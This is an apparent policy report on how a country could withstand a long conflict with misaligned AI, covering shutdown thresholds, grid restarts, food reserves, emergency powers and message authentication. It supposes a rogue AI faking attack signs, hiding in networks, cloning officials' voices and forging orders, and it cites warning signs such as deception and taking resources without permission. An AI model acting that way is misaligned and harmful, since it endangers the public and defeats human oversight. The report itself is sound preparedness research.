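If an AI attack would kill 10 million people and a shutdown to stop it would kill 1 million, leaders should wait to order the shutdown until they think an attack is more than 10% likely. If reserves cut the deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Both thresholds are higher if the shutdown might fail. With reserves, leaders could act earlier and on weaker evidence, before the AI had spread as far. They would also act on more false alarms, and an AI might fake signs of an attack to provoke a shutdown.

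A reserve of one essential supply is of little use without the others. A country with nine months of grain but only four days of fuel for its waterworks can endure a blackout for about four days. The table gives rough figures for a rich country that has made no special preparations.

| Supply | What keeps it going at first | When serious harm begins | Main fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Batteries and generators, for hours to days | Hours for people on home ventilators, days in freezing weather | Local generation, restarting the grid in sections |
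| Water | Towers and tanks, for about a day | About three days without anything to drink | Generators at pumping stations, wells |
| Medicine | Stocks in pharmacies and hospitals, often for weeks | Days for people who run out of insulin or miss dialysis | Larger stocks, paper records |
| Communications | Batteries at phone masts, for several hours | As soon as somebody cannot call an ambulance | Radio, messengers |
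| Payments | Cash in wallets and tills, for days | Days, once people cannot buy food | Cash, offline cards, credit |
| Food | Shops and kitchens, for days to two weeks | Weeks for healthy adults, sooner for infants | Public reserves, rationing |

### Restarting a dead grid

Electricity matters most because every other supply in the table depends on it. Power companies control most substations remotely. If the data networks were cut, the power would not necessarily go out, but the companies would have to send staff to read instruments and work switches by hand, and automation has left them with fewer people who can do this.

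A full blackout is hard to reverse because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers therefore begin with a black start, using a station that can start without outside power, such as a hydroelectric plant with a small diesel generator. The first station powers a line to a larger one, and engineers then reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would slow the generators and shut them down again. They build several separate islands of supply this way, then match their frequencies and join them.

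Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a blackout on 28 April 2025. A cascade of excessive voltages disconnected generators across the peninsula, and more than 50 million people lost power within seconds. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Spain restarted its grid using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, while Portugal relied mainly on one hydroelectric and one gas-fired plant. Portugal's transmission grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

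Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Many phone masts stopped working when their batteries ran out, and shops that stayed open often took only cash. Hospitals kept working on generators. Three members of a family in Galicia died, apparently from the fumes of a generator at home, so backup equipment can kill people who have never practised using it.

The Iberian restart was fast because the equipment was intact, France and Morocco still had power, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. A conflict with AI could remove all three advantages. European rules require grid operators to have telephone links that work for at least 24 hours without outside power. That was enough in 2025 but would not be in a shutdown lasting weeks. Damage to hardware would be worse still. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) note in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that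 manufacturers often build large transformers to order, which takes 12 to 24 months. A country that wants a quick restart therefore needs spare transformers as well as trained crews.

A deliberate blackout would also hurt people before it hurt the AI, because large data centres commonly keep enough diesel to run for a day or more. Disconnecting their generators as well would allow a shorter blackout for everyone else.

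### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022 and has continued them for more than four years. The strikes have repeatedly cut power to large parts of the country, but engineers have always restored at least some supply. Grid operators ration electricity through scheduled outages and try to keep hospitals and waterworks connected.

Cold makes the outages much more dangerous. Many Ukrainian flats are heated by hot water from a central plant, so losing one plant or its pumps can leave thousands of buildings cold. The Ukraine Health Cluster, which coordinates medical aid, reports that attacks between 27 and 30 December 2025 left more than a million homes without reliable heat or electricity. On 9 January 2026, nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv lost heating when it was about −17 to −20 °C outside. A volunteer quoted by UN Ukraine said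 some flats cooled to 5 °C.

Ukraine's main fallback for the public is a network of "Points of Invincibility", heated rooms and tents where people can warm up, charge their phones and get a hot drink. Ukrinform's *SES deploys around 730 “points of invincibility” across Ukraine* reports a total of about 7,000. The State Emergency Service runs more than 730 of them, mostly at fire stations, and sends mobile points to districts with long power cuts. According to razomua.media's *1,395 Points of Invincibility in Kyiv*, nearly 9,000 people turned to the service's points in a single day. That is few for a capital of about three million, though the figure leaves out points run by others. Most people seem to stay at home if they can, so the points cannot replace home heating.

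The points themselves need fuel and internet connections. *Coordination Headquarters meeting on the organisation of Invincibility Points held* records officials' concern about both, and directs people to an app or a website to find the nearest point. In a conflict with AI, the app might be offline or compromised, so it would be safer to put the points in fixed, well-known locations such as schools and fire stations.

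Generators can keep essential services running but cannot replace a grid. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Five Weeks of Continuous Support During the Energy Crisis* (2026) describes the distribution of 560 generators with a total capacity of 9.16 megawatts, or about 16 kilowatts each. One could power a shelter or a small clinic, but together they would fill about 3% of the 300-megawatt gap that Helme's *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (2026) reported in September 2026. At that time, Ukraine's plans for protecting services over the winter were only 47% complete. In November, Bondarenko's *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (2026) reported that a record amount of new generation would still not be enough for the winter, and that a former head of the grid operator considered the programme effectively a failure.

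Repairs are also becoming harder. The power station in Kherson stopped working in December 2025 because nobody could repair it, according to OSW's *A devastating blow to Kyiv's energy infrastructure* (2025). The refugee agency UNHCR reports that the city of Shostka had no electricity for a month. In October 2026 President Zelensky counted 76 strikes on energy facilities in one week and said attacks in one night had cut off at least 550,000 families, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that by 4 December the grid operator had extended outages to most regions, and that the energy minister accused Russia of targeting repair crews.

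Ukraine is the best evidence that a modern society can function for years with a badly damaged grid. But it has had help that might be missing in a global conflict with AI, including electricity from the European Union, donated generators and imported diesel. Its engineers could also generally trust their own control systems. A rogue AI inside a grid's control systems might do less physical damage than missiles but leave engineers unsure whether any repair had worked.

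### Water and medicine

Most waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water. In a power cut, towers and hillside tanks can supply a town by gravity for about a day before the taps run dry, starting on upper floors. Sewage pumps also stop, and dirty water begins to cause disease. If only the data networks fail, staff can usually run pumps and add chlorine by hand, provided the plant still has manual controls and someone knows how to use them.

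Generators and fuel for the main pumping stations are a much better investment than lorries, which cannot replace a national water system. Aid agencies plan for about 15 litres of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and basic washing. For ten million people that is 150 million litres a day, or 7,500 loads for lorries carrying 20,000 litres each. Wells also help where the groundwater is clean. Berlin, for example, maintains about 2,000 street pumps for emergencies, many of them hand-operated.

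If power or medical supplies failed, some patients would be in danger much sooner than others. A home ventilator's battery may last only hours. Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, and each session requires power and more than 100 litres of purified water. People with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin, which keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. A government that knew how many people depended on each treatment could decide in advance which clinics must stay open. Gruetzemacher lists pharmaceuticals among the priorities for resilience but leaves the details to later research.

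A network failure alone can disrupt hospitals for months. In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers at Ireland's public health service, and the service shut down its whole network. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. If recovering from an attack by ordinary criminals takes that long, hospitals should be ready to work on paper throughout a long conflict.

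### Communications and payments

Phone masts have batteries that last a few hours, and only some have generators. Broadcast radio is the simplest replacement, because one transmitter with its own fuel can reach millions of cheap battery sets, and a plain analogue receiver contains no software to hack. However, an AI could still transmit on the same frequency, and listeners cannot reply. Hospitals, fire stations and town halls would need hand-held or amateur radios, or messengers, to communicate with each other.

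Small Wars Journal recommends that civilian services copy a US military planning rule called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). Each critical function gets three backups in a fixed order. Backups help only if they fail for different reasons. A waterworks that planned to use email, then an internet phone, then a messaging app and finally a mobile phone would lose all four at once. It would probably keep at least one if it planned to use a mobile phone, a landline, a radio and a cyclist instead.

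Card payments need power and a data link at the shop, and working computers at the banks. Without these, even a fully stocked shop cannot sell food normally. Small Wars Journal reports that Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, worried in 2021 that an attack on the ability to track payments could trigger a market collapse. It also suggests that households keep some cash. But most people hold only enough for a few days, and cash machines fail along with the network.

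Cards can work offline if the shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. The shop or the bank then bears the risk that the customer's account can't cover the payment, so offline payments need a spending limit and a rule about who covers the losses. They also need the bank's records to survive, which is a good reason to keep copies that no network can reach.

People who know each other can trade on credit for months. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, people kept trading by writing cheques that nobody could clear, and the economy kept growing. Shopkeepers and publicans often knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept. But notes and coins were still in circulation, and people expected the banks to reopen with their records intact. Such a system would be much harder to run among strangers in a large city.

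### Food without working infrastructure

Food would probably run short in shops long before it ran out in the country. Supermarkets use sales data from their tills to decide what each lorry should carry, so if the network failed, depot staff would not know where to send stock. Paper records could also guide deliveries, though less precisely. Under British rationing in the Second World War, households registered with particular shops, and officials supplied each shop according to its number of registered customers. Preparing lists of each shop's customers in advance would cost little, but lorries would still need fuel to make the deliveries.

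If the infrastructure stayed down for a year or more, harvests would fall too. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how a worldwide electricity failure would affect yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. They list globally coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes of such a failure. Using maps of yields, climate, soil and farming methods, they estimated how much yields depend on irrigation, nitrogen, pesticides and machinery, then reduced these inputs in the model.

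In the first year, farmers lose all irrigation that relies on powered pumps and have only leftover fertiliser and pesticides, roughly a tenth of the normal amount, but they still have diesel for their machines. From the second year, they have no diesel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides, and work the land with draught animals.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
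|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in the regions with the most industrial farming. Average yields fall by almost 48% in North America in the later years, and by about 26% in Africa. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose up to 75%.

These estimates are probably too optimistic, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. They had no global data on seeds, although many farmers buy new seed each year from large companies whose production would also stop. An earlier published estimate put the fall in yields at 60%. The model also produces some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides. It assumes that the world's diesel stocks are reserved for farming, which would use up most of them in a year, and that essential transport runs on petrol, but most lorries burn diesel, as do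 the generators at hospitals and waterworks.

Trade would shrink as well. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined these yields for the later years with trade records from 2022. In the model, a country whose yields fall by 30% exports 30% less to each customer. Most countries lose between a quarter and half of their food imports. For wheat, the usual loss is 20 to 30%, but some African and European countries lose 40 to 60%.

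Governments might export less than the model assumes. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 40% to 60 tonnes, in the model it exports 18 and keeps 42. But a government short of bread would be tempted to keep all 60, leaving its customers with nothing. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that export bans could set off a chain reaction, with each country holding back food because it doubts that others will sell to it. The estimated 25 to 50% loss of imports therefore depends on governments continuing to export when their own people are short of food.

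People could offset some of the loss by using crops and farmland differently. Jehn and colleagues point out that farms feed much of the traded maize and soya to animals, that other land is used to grow tobacco and crops for biofuel, and that many rich countries waste about a third of their food. The livestock industry also holds large stores of feed grain that people could eat in an emergency.

The two studies are not independent, since Jehn and colleagues use the yields from the earlier study and the two share authors. Several of these researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025), by another ALLFED team, lists AI among the possible causes of a sudden worldwide food shock.

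ALLFED is best known for research on "resilient foods", which people could produce when ordinary farming fails, such as seaweed, sugar from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Researchers developed most of these ideas for a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks the sun but some factories still work. Moersdorf and colleagues note that most of these foods depend on industry in some way, so they would be of limited use in a long blackout. Low-technology methods, such as extracting nutrients from leaves, would be more useful in a blackout but need more research.

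ALLFED also cites work on whether people could modify cars to run on wood gas and use them to generate electricity for critical services. Heating wood with too little air to burn it completely produces this gas, which can fuel a petrol engine. Many Europeans drove on it during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) makes almost the opposite assumption to Moersdorf and colleagues. In its main scenario, the United States loses all its crops and foreign trade but its infrastructure is undamaged. A shutdown that cut data networks for a few weeks would differ from both cases because farms could keep producing and most factories could keep their power. The first problem would be moving and sharing out existing food.

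### Finland's reserves

Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied food shocks, but says no state has acted on their work. Some countries still hold large reserves for older reasons. Finland, the best-known example, holds them because much of its trade crosses the Baltic Sea and a war could cut that trade off.

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency aims to hold enough grain for about nine months of normal consumption. The country's target for imported fuels is about five months' supply, including stocks that companies must hold by law. Drug manufacturers, importers and hospitals must also keep several months' supply of many essential medicines. A small charge on fuel and electricity funds the agency, which protects it from yearly budget disputes, much as the building law protected Finland's shelters.

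The agency also brings together firms in sectors such as food, energy, transport and finance to plan with officials how they would keep working in a crisis. This planning may be as valuable as the stocks, because mills, bakeries and hauliers must still turn stored grain into food and deliver it.

Finland opened its reserve of protective equipment in March 2020, when other countries were competing for masks. The reserve gave the country time but lacked some of what it needed. In April the head of the stockpiling agency resigned after it had spent millions of euros on Chinese masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals. The grain and fuel reserves have not faced a comparable test, and Finland built them for blocked imports rather than for a conflict in which nobody can trust the country's computers.

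### A year's grain for ten million people

At 2,100 kilocalories a day, a person needs 766,500 kilocalories a year. Wheat contains about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, so that is about 225 kg per person, and ten million people need

10,000,000 × 225 kg = 2.25 million tonnes.

Export wheat mostly cost between about $200 and $270 a tonne in 2025. At $250, the grain would cost about $560 million, or $56 per person, and each $50 change in the price would change that total by about $110 million. If storage cost $25 a tonne each year, including replacing old grain, it would add about $56 million a year. Over ten years, storage would cost as much as the wheat, and the two together would average about $11 per person per year, not including new silos.

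The reserve would last longer if farms were still producing. If harvests fell by 45% in a country that normally grows just enough food to feed itself, a full year's reserve could cover the shortfall for a little over two years.

One country could buy this much without greatly disturbing the market, but all countries together could not. A year's wheat for eight billion people would be 1.8 billion tonnes, more than twice the annual world harvest. Moersdorf and colleagues report that global food reserves typically last four to seven months, and warn that building them up could raise prices and worsen hunger today. Countries would have to buy slowly, preferably after good harvests.

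Grain alone would keep most people alive but not healthy. The daily ration of about 620 grams contains roughly 75 grams of protein, which is enough, but the protein is short of lysine, an amino acid the body cannot make. The ration also has very little fat and no vitamin C or B12, and scurvy can appear after one to three months without vitamin C. Beans, oil, iodised salt and vitamin tablets would fill most of these gaps. Infants without breast milk would need formula, and people with coeliac disease cannot eat wheat.

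The calculation also assumes that people eat the whole grain. Making white flour removes about a quarter of it, which would raise the requirement to about 2.8 million tonnes. A household that received unmilled wheat would need clean water, cooking fuel, and a way to grind the grain.

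## Which institutions, community ties and public messages would help?

A grain reserve is useful only if somebody has the authority to open it and people believe the announcement. Researchers have run good experiments on some kinds of training and communication. There is much less evidence on how to govern a country under attack by an AI, and most of it comes from exercises and analogies.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

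RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players advise the US president during a cyberattack of unknown origin, gives some idea of how a government might make these decisions. The attack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. By the second half, the AI agents behind it are taking over factories. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals and staff, and the rest were analysts.

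Players struggled to determine whether China or a rogue AI was responsible for the attack. They would have responded to a Chinese attack by mobilising forces around Taiwan, but doing so would have lost them the Chinese help they wanted in locking down networks against a rogue AI. They also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible and that a government could prepare now, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

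They also did not know which machines to switch off. Every group wanted to shut down particular systems, but players doubted that the US government could do this at short notice because it would need help from the many companies that make and run them. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. The exercise did not establish whether the things players thought they lacked would have helped them.

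*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on how to define these incidents and on criteria for detecting them, and that developers rehearse how to escalate a warning. Governments should also consider requiring developers to report incidents, and should protect employees who speak out. The late disclosure of the Medicare breach shows why voluntary reporting may not be enough.

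*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes grading the evidence on a scale from Level 0, where nobody has observed any warning signs, to Level 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, and cases that combine at least three of seven warning signs, such as deception and taking resources without permission. The attack on Hugging Face arguably combined three, yet it lasted only days. A government that had promised a national shutdown at Level 4 might have ordered one unnecessarily.

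Drastic measures need stronger evidence than mild ones, so a workable plan would state how much evidence each measure requires, which official may order it, who takes over if that official is unreachable, and who must confirm the order.

Government would also have to keep working if its networks became unusable. In 1939 Britain appointed regional commissioners who could govern their areas if an attack cut them off from London. They never had to take full control, so the plan was never fully tested. A similar arrangement would suit a conflict in which ministers could not trust their phones, provided the commissioners had written instructions and clear limits. Public records would need protection too. In 2022 Ukraine copied its state registers to cloud servers abroad to save them from missiles. A rogue AI might reach those servers, so a country would also need offline copies.

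### What governments have begun

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society, a nonprofit, points out that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

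On 12 October 2026, Britain announced work on incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond. Ministers will also examine how organisations could report near misses, and whether a pending cyber security bill should do more to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control. The only results so far come from two pilots, in which advanced AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

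Elsewhere in Europe, senior German, Dutch and French officials have begun to practise responding to an AI-enabled cyberattack by playing cabinet members in table-top exercises (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The attackers in the scenario were criminals, not a misaligned AI, and they exploited a fictional model.

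Exercises achieve little if nobody acts on the results. Britain rehearsed a pandemic in 2016, and the report warned that the country could not cope with a severe one. Driscoll (2026) notes in *Action stations* that officials acted on few of the recommendations before COVID-19 arrived, and that almost no departments had even prepared for remote working.

### Whom do the companies' plans protect?

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

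The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI said it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. As Curi describes them, the plans mostly protect the companies' political position and would not restore water supplies, though better-informed legislators might write better laws, which would benefit everyone.

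A plan to protect the public would concentrate on what only AI companies can provide. In the RAND exercise, players expected to depend on AI developers to analyse a rogue system. Companies could agree in advance to hand over records of what an AI had done and a list of the computers running it. They could also keep engineers on call whom officials could reach without the internet. Companies would need to keep these promises even if they expected the evidence to be used against them in court.

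### Limits on emergency powers

A government fighting an AI would want powers to cut off networks, seize equipment and ration food. Governments already misuse some of these powers. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests or conflicts. A leader could also blame a rogue AI for what political opponents do, and if the evidence were secret, few people could check the claim.

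Stronger emergency powers do not necessarily save lives. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) compared national constitutions and found that, after allowing for the severity of a natural disaster, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The correlation does not prove this, and an AI attack might require faster decisions than an earthquake.

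Time limits are the most common safeguard on emergency powers. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can issue new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes or introduce conscription. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority, rising from a simple majority to 60%, 70% and then 80%. At the 80% stage, 101 members of a 500-member parliament could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

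Requiring a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed protects strongly against a would-be dictator, but it is risky in a shutdown, because a minority could block renewal and restore the networks while the AI was still hiding in them. One answer would be to require rising majorities only for detention and censorship, and an ordinary vote for technical measures such as keeping data centres disconnected.

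Any such limit depends on legislators being able to meet. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, 190 members got into the parliament building despite soldiers and police, and within hours they voted unanimously to end it. A parliament preparing for a conflict with AI should know where it would gather and how it would count votes on paper.

### What community programmes can do

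Personal contact can persuade households to prepare. In Los Angeles, David Eisenman and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 231 Latino residents to either a small discussion led by a local health worker or information sent by post. Three months later, among people who had started without emergency water, 93% of the discussion group said they now had some, compared with 67% of the mailing group. The discussions also persuaded more families to agree on how they would contact each other. These results are self-reported, so they may be too favourable.

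Tara Heagele (2016) reviewed the research on household emergency kits and found no evidence that people who had one fared better in disasters. The kits may still help, since bottled water is useful when the taps are dry, but nobody has measured how many lives they save.

Volunteers in a long conflict would need regular practice, because people can learn practical skills quickly but also forget them. Eric Goralnick and colleagues (2018) tested whether members of the public could stop severe bleeding with a tourniquet. About 88% of those who had just taken a short course applied it correctly, compared with 16% of untrained people. When the trained group was retested three to nine months later, only about 55% succeeded.

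The best evidence that such training saves lives in war comes from mined areas of northern Iraq and Cambodia. Hans Husum and colleagues (2003) trained 135 local paramedics and about 5,200 other residents there to treat the wounded before they reached hospital. Over five years, the share of patients who died fell from 40% to about 15%. The study had no comparison group, and the paramedics probably accounted for much of the improvement. The gain would be smaller where ambulances normally arrive in minutes, unless the conflict had stopped them.

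Many countries train civilians more broadly. Brookings describes Finland's courses for business, media and political leaders, and Poland's plans to offer basic military and survival training to every interested adult. It recommends similar civic training for the United States but does not report what the existing courses have achieved. Studies of America's volunteer Community Emergency Response Teams mostly measure volunteers' knowledge and confidence and do not show whether fewer people die where the teams are active.

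Creating trust between neighbours is harder than teaching first aid. Communities with more social capital have tended to do better in disasters, but this doesn't show that a programme can produce social capital. In Sierra Leone, Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) studied 236 villages, half of which were randomly chosen to receive grants and help with organising local projects. The chosen villages got better facilities, but their residents were no more likely to act together afterwards. A similar trial in Liberia by James Fearon, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein (2009) found more cooperation. Governments should therefore expect modest results and choose projects that are worth having even if trust does not rise.

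Local hubs could give people somewhere to check rumours if the internet failed. The Wellington region in New Zealand has more than 100 community emergency hubs, mostly in schools, where residents can meet after an earthquake to share information and match people who need help with those who can give it. Each has a box of instructions and a two-way radio. Most evidence of how well the hubs work comes from exercises, and there is no good estimate of their effect on survival.

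### Candid warnings

*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019), by John Drury, Holly Carter and colleagues, makes twelve recommendations to emergency managers and the public, based on research into how survivors behave, including work on the London bombings. Most of the advice concerns building a shared identity and communicating well, which the researchers see as connected. People who get honest, practical information are more likely to feel that the authorities are on their side, and so to act on what they hear. Officials should plan for a public that wants to help, work with groups that people already belong to, and explain the reasons for their instructions.

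Nobody has tested the twelve recommendations together, but experiments have tested some of the ideas behind them. Carter and colleagues (2014) put 111 volunteers through a decontamination drill for a chemical attack. The group that heard why decontamination would protect their health, and exactly what to do, finished fastest and with the least confusion. Proulx and Sime (1991) ran evacuation drills at an underground station in Newcastle. People were still in the station almost 15 minutes after an alarm bell alone, but it emptied in under six minutes with announcements about what was happening and where to go.

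These were short exercises without real danger. Candour may also reduce compliance somewhat. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. In a conflict lasting months, a government would need people to trust its later instructions too, so candour would probably help it more than it hurt.

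*Erfarenheter kan påverka hur vi tolkar Sveriges krisråd* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes Swedish research in which an official booklet on crisis and war reassured some readers and worried others, depending partly on their experiences and how well they knew the language. Local volunteers who know their neighbours could answer questions that a booklet leaves open.

### Proving that a message is real

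In 1940 BBC newsreaders began giving their names on air, so that listeners would learn their voices and recognise an enemy impostor. This would not work against an AI that can clone a voice. Officials need a way to prove their identity that an AI cannot copy and that people can check without the internet.

Paper code words are the simplest way to show that an order is genuine. The government prints a list of random words and delivers sealed copies by hand to fire stations and schools. Each genuine order includes the next word on the list, and the person receiving it crosses the word off. With 10,000 possible words, a forger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the next one. But anyone who photographs the list can forge orders, so only a few trusted people could hold copies. Everyone else would have to rely on them to relay orders in person.

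Digital signatures could let more people verify government messages. The government would keep a secret key on a computer that never connects to a network, and print a matching public key in a booklet for every household. The secret key produces a different signature for each message. A simple offline receiver can use the public key to check a signature, but cannot create one. Each message would also need a date and a number, so that an AI could not pass off an old order as new. Someone could still tamper with the receivers, or deceive or coerce the officials who hold the secret key. Deception and coercion would be harder if three of five officials, in different places, had to approve each message.

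Nobody has tried either method on a whole population in wartime, and frightened people might not stop to check. Sending warnings through two separate channels is less secure but easier. On 7 September 2026, Sweden tested phone alerts in Stockholm and Gotland at the same time as its outdoor sirens, according to Krisinformation.se's *Varningslarmet SE-Alert testas* (2026). If warnings use both, an AI that controlled only the phones could not fake the full warning. A genuine channel can also carry a mistake. In January 2018 an official alert wrongly told people in Hawaii that a missile was coming, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones.

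Sweden has a different answer to one kind of fake, the false order to stop resisting. The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018) quotes the notice in the official booklet: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The booklet dates from the Second World War, when impersonating a government was already a danger. On the day Germany invaded neighbouring Norway in 1940, Vidkun Quisling declared himself head of government on the radio and told people to stop resisting. International Business Times' *Swedish Government Distributing 'In Case of War' Instructions to Every Citizen* reports that the latest edition has moved the notice to one of the first pages.

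The notice works because people know in advance to ignore any announcement of surrender, so they do not have to judge whether the prime minister's face or voice is real. A similar notice for a conflict with AI could state that no official will ever ask people by phone or online to reconnect equipment during a shutdown.

However, a government can make such a rule only for messages it will never need to send. If Sweden's leaders did want a ceasefire, they would have trouble convincing their own citizens. A government may need to order an evacuation or announce that a shutdown is over, so it could not declare all such messages false. It would still need to authenticate them with signatures, code words or someone delivering them in person.

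### Three days' supplies and a conflict of months

Sweden now has one of the most developed versions of total defence. Swedish Chamber's *The brochure “In case of crisis or war” delivered* (2024) reports that 5.2 million households received the booklet in autumn 2024. The authorities ask people to be ready to manage at home for at least a week (Norup, *Så preppar kommunerna inför beredskapsveckan*, 2026). In September 2026 the government also extended compulsory civilian service and told county authorities to get faster at preparing shelters (Regeringskansliet, *Civilplikten utökas och förmågan att snabbt ställa i ordning skyddsrum stärks*, 2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish civil defence report tracks progress on Ukraine war lessons* (2026) describes work on offline payments, backup water supplies and a system that lets phones switch to another company's network.

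*Beredskap behöver bli en naturlig del i vardagen*, an article in the farming magazine Jordbruksaktuellt, reports that 63% of Swedes had done nothing to prepare for a crisis. But only 37% thought their food would last a week or less, and 14% thought it would run out within three days. Some people who have never prepared therefore probably have more than a week's food at home.

The European Commission recommended in March 2025 that people be able to manage for 72 hours, and Britain adopted the same period for its Be Ready campaign on 22 October 2026. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) lists the recommended supplies, including food, bottled water, cash and a battery or wind-up FM radio. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) adds that people who may need extra help should join a register that utility companies use in power and water cuts.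 In a long blackout, this register could help officials find people who depend on medical equipment at home.

More than 500 organisations have agreed to promote the UK's three-year resilience campaign, but it is too early for figures on household uptake. *UK to launch national resilience campaign this year* (Langford, 2026) reported that ministers had promised more information about threats from hostile states, but the launch announcement concentrated on storms and wildfires. This focus may make the advice easier to accept, since many people already know what a storm can do, but it doesn't explain why a disruption might last much longer.

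In the harsher shutdown example earlier, services are out for 15 weeks. Three days of supplies would cover less than 3% of that time, and a week's supplies less than 7%. The British campaign's website, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), describes the supplies as a way to manage while help reaches those who need it most. If 60% of a city of 100,000 people have enough food for three days, officials have to feed 40,000 people on each of those days and all 100,000 on the fourth. The supplies save officials 180,000 daily rations and give them time to organise, but do not reduce the number of people who will eventually need food.

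Household stocks can also prevent a run on the shops. In the earlier pasta example, if 600 of the 1,000 households already had a spare pack, demand would rise to 650 packs a week instead of 1,250. This works only if people buy the spare pack while shops can still replace it. Advice to stock up could help empty the shelves if it came after a conflict had begun.

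## Is the preparation worth its cost, and what should come first?

Two people can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether to prepare for a long conflict with it. A simple model shows why. Let *c* be the chance of a conflict with misaligned AI in the next ten years. Let *o* be the chance that such a conflict stays open long enough for preparation to matter, and *i* the share of the stakes *S* that preparation would then save. Preparation also brings benefits in other disasters, *B*, and has side effects, *E*. Its value is

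*c* × *o* × *i* × *S* + *B* − *E*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an optimist and a sceptic both put the chance of conflict at 5% and the improvement from preparation at 5%. The optimist thinks a conflict has a 10% chance of staying open, so the first three terms multiply to 0.025%. The sceptic expects people to lose almost at once and puts the chance of a conflict staying open at 0.1%, which gives 0.00025%. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from their estimates of whether a conflict would stay open.

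A country of ten million people, all of whose lives are at stake, might spend $2 billion on a ten-year programme. This would pay for the year's wheat in the earlier example and ten years of storage, with nearly $900 million left for everything else. The optimist expects the programme to save 2,500 lives, at $800,000 each, while the sceptic expects it to save 25, at $80 million each. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, the programme is well worth its cost on the optimist's estimate but not on the sceptic's.

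The sceptic might change their mind if the programme also helped in other disasters. If each life saved is valued at $13 million, the programme would have to save about 130 more people over the decade in pandemics, wars and blackouts. If there were a 20% chance that decade of a pandemic that would kill 20,000 people, cutting its deaths by 5% would save 200 people on average. But a year's supply of wheat would do little in a pandemic, so the sceptic would rather buy medicines and generators.

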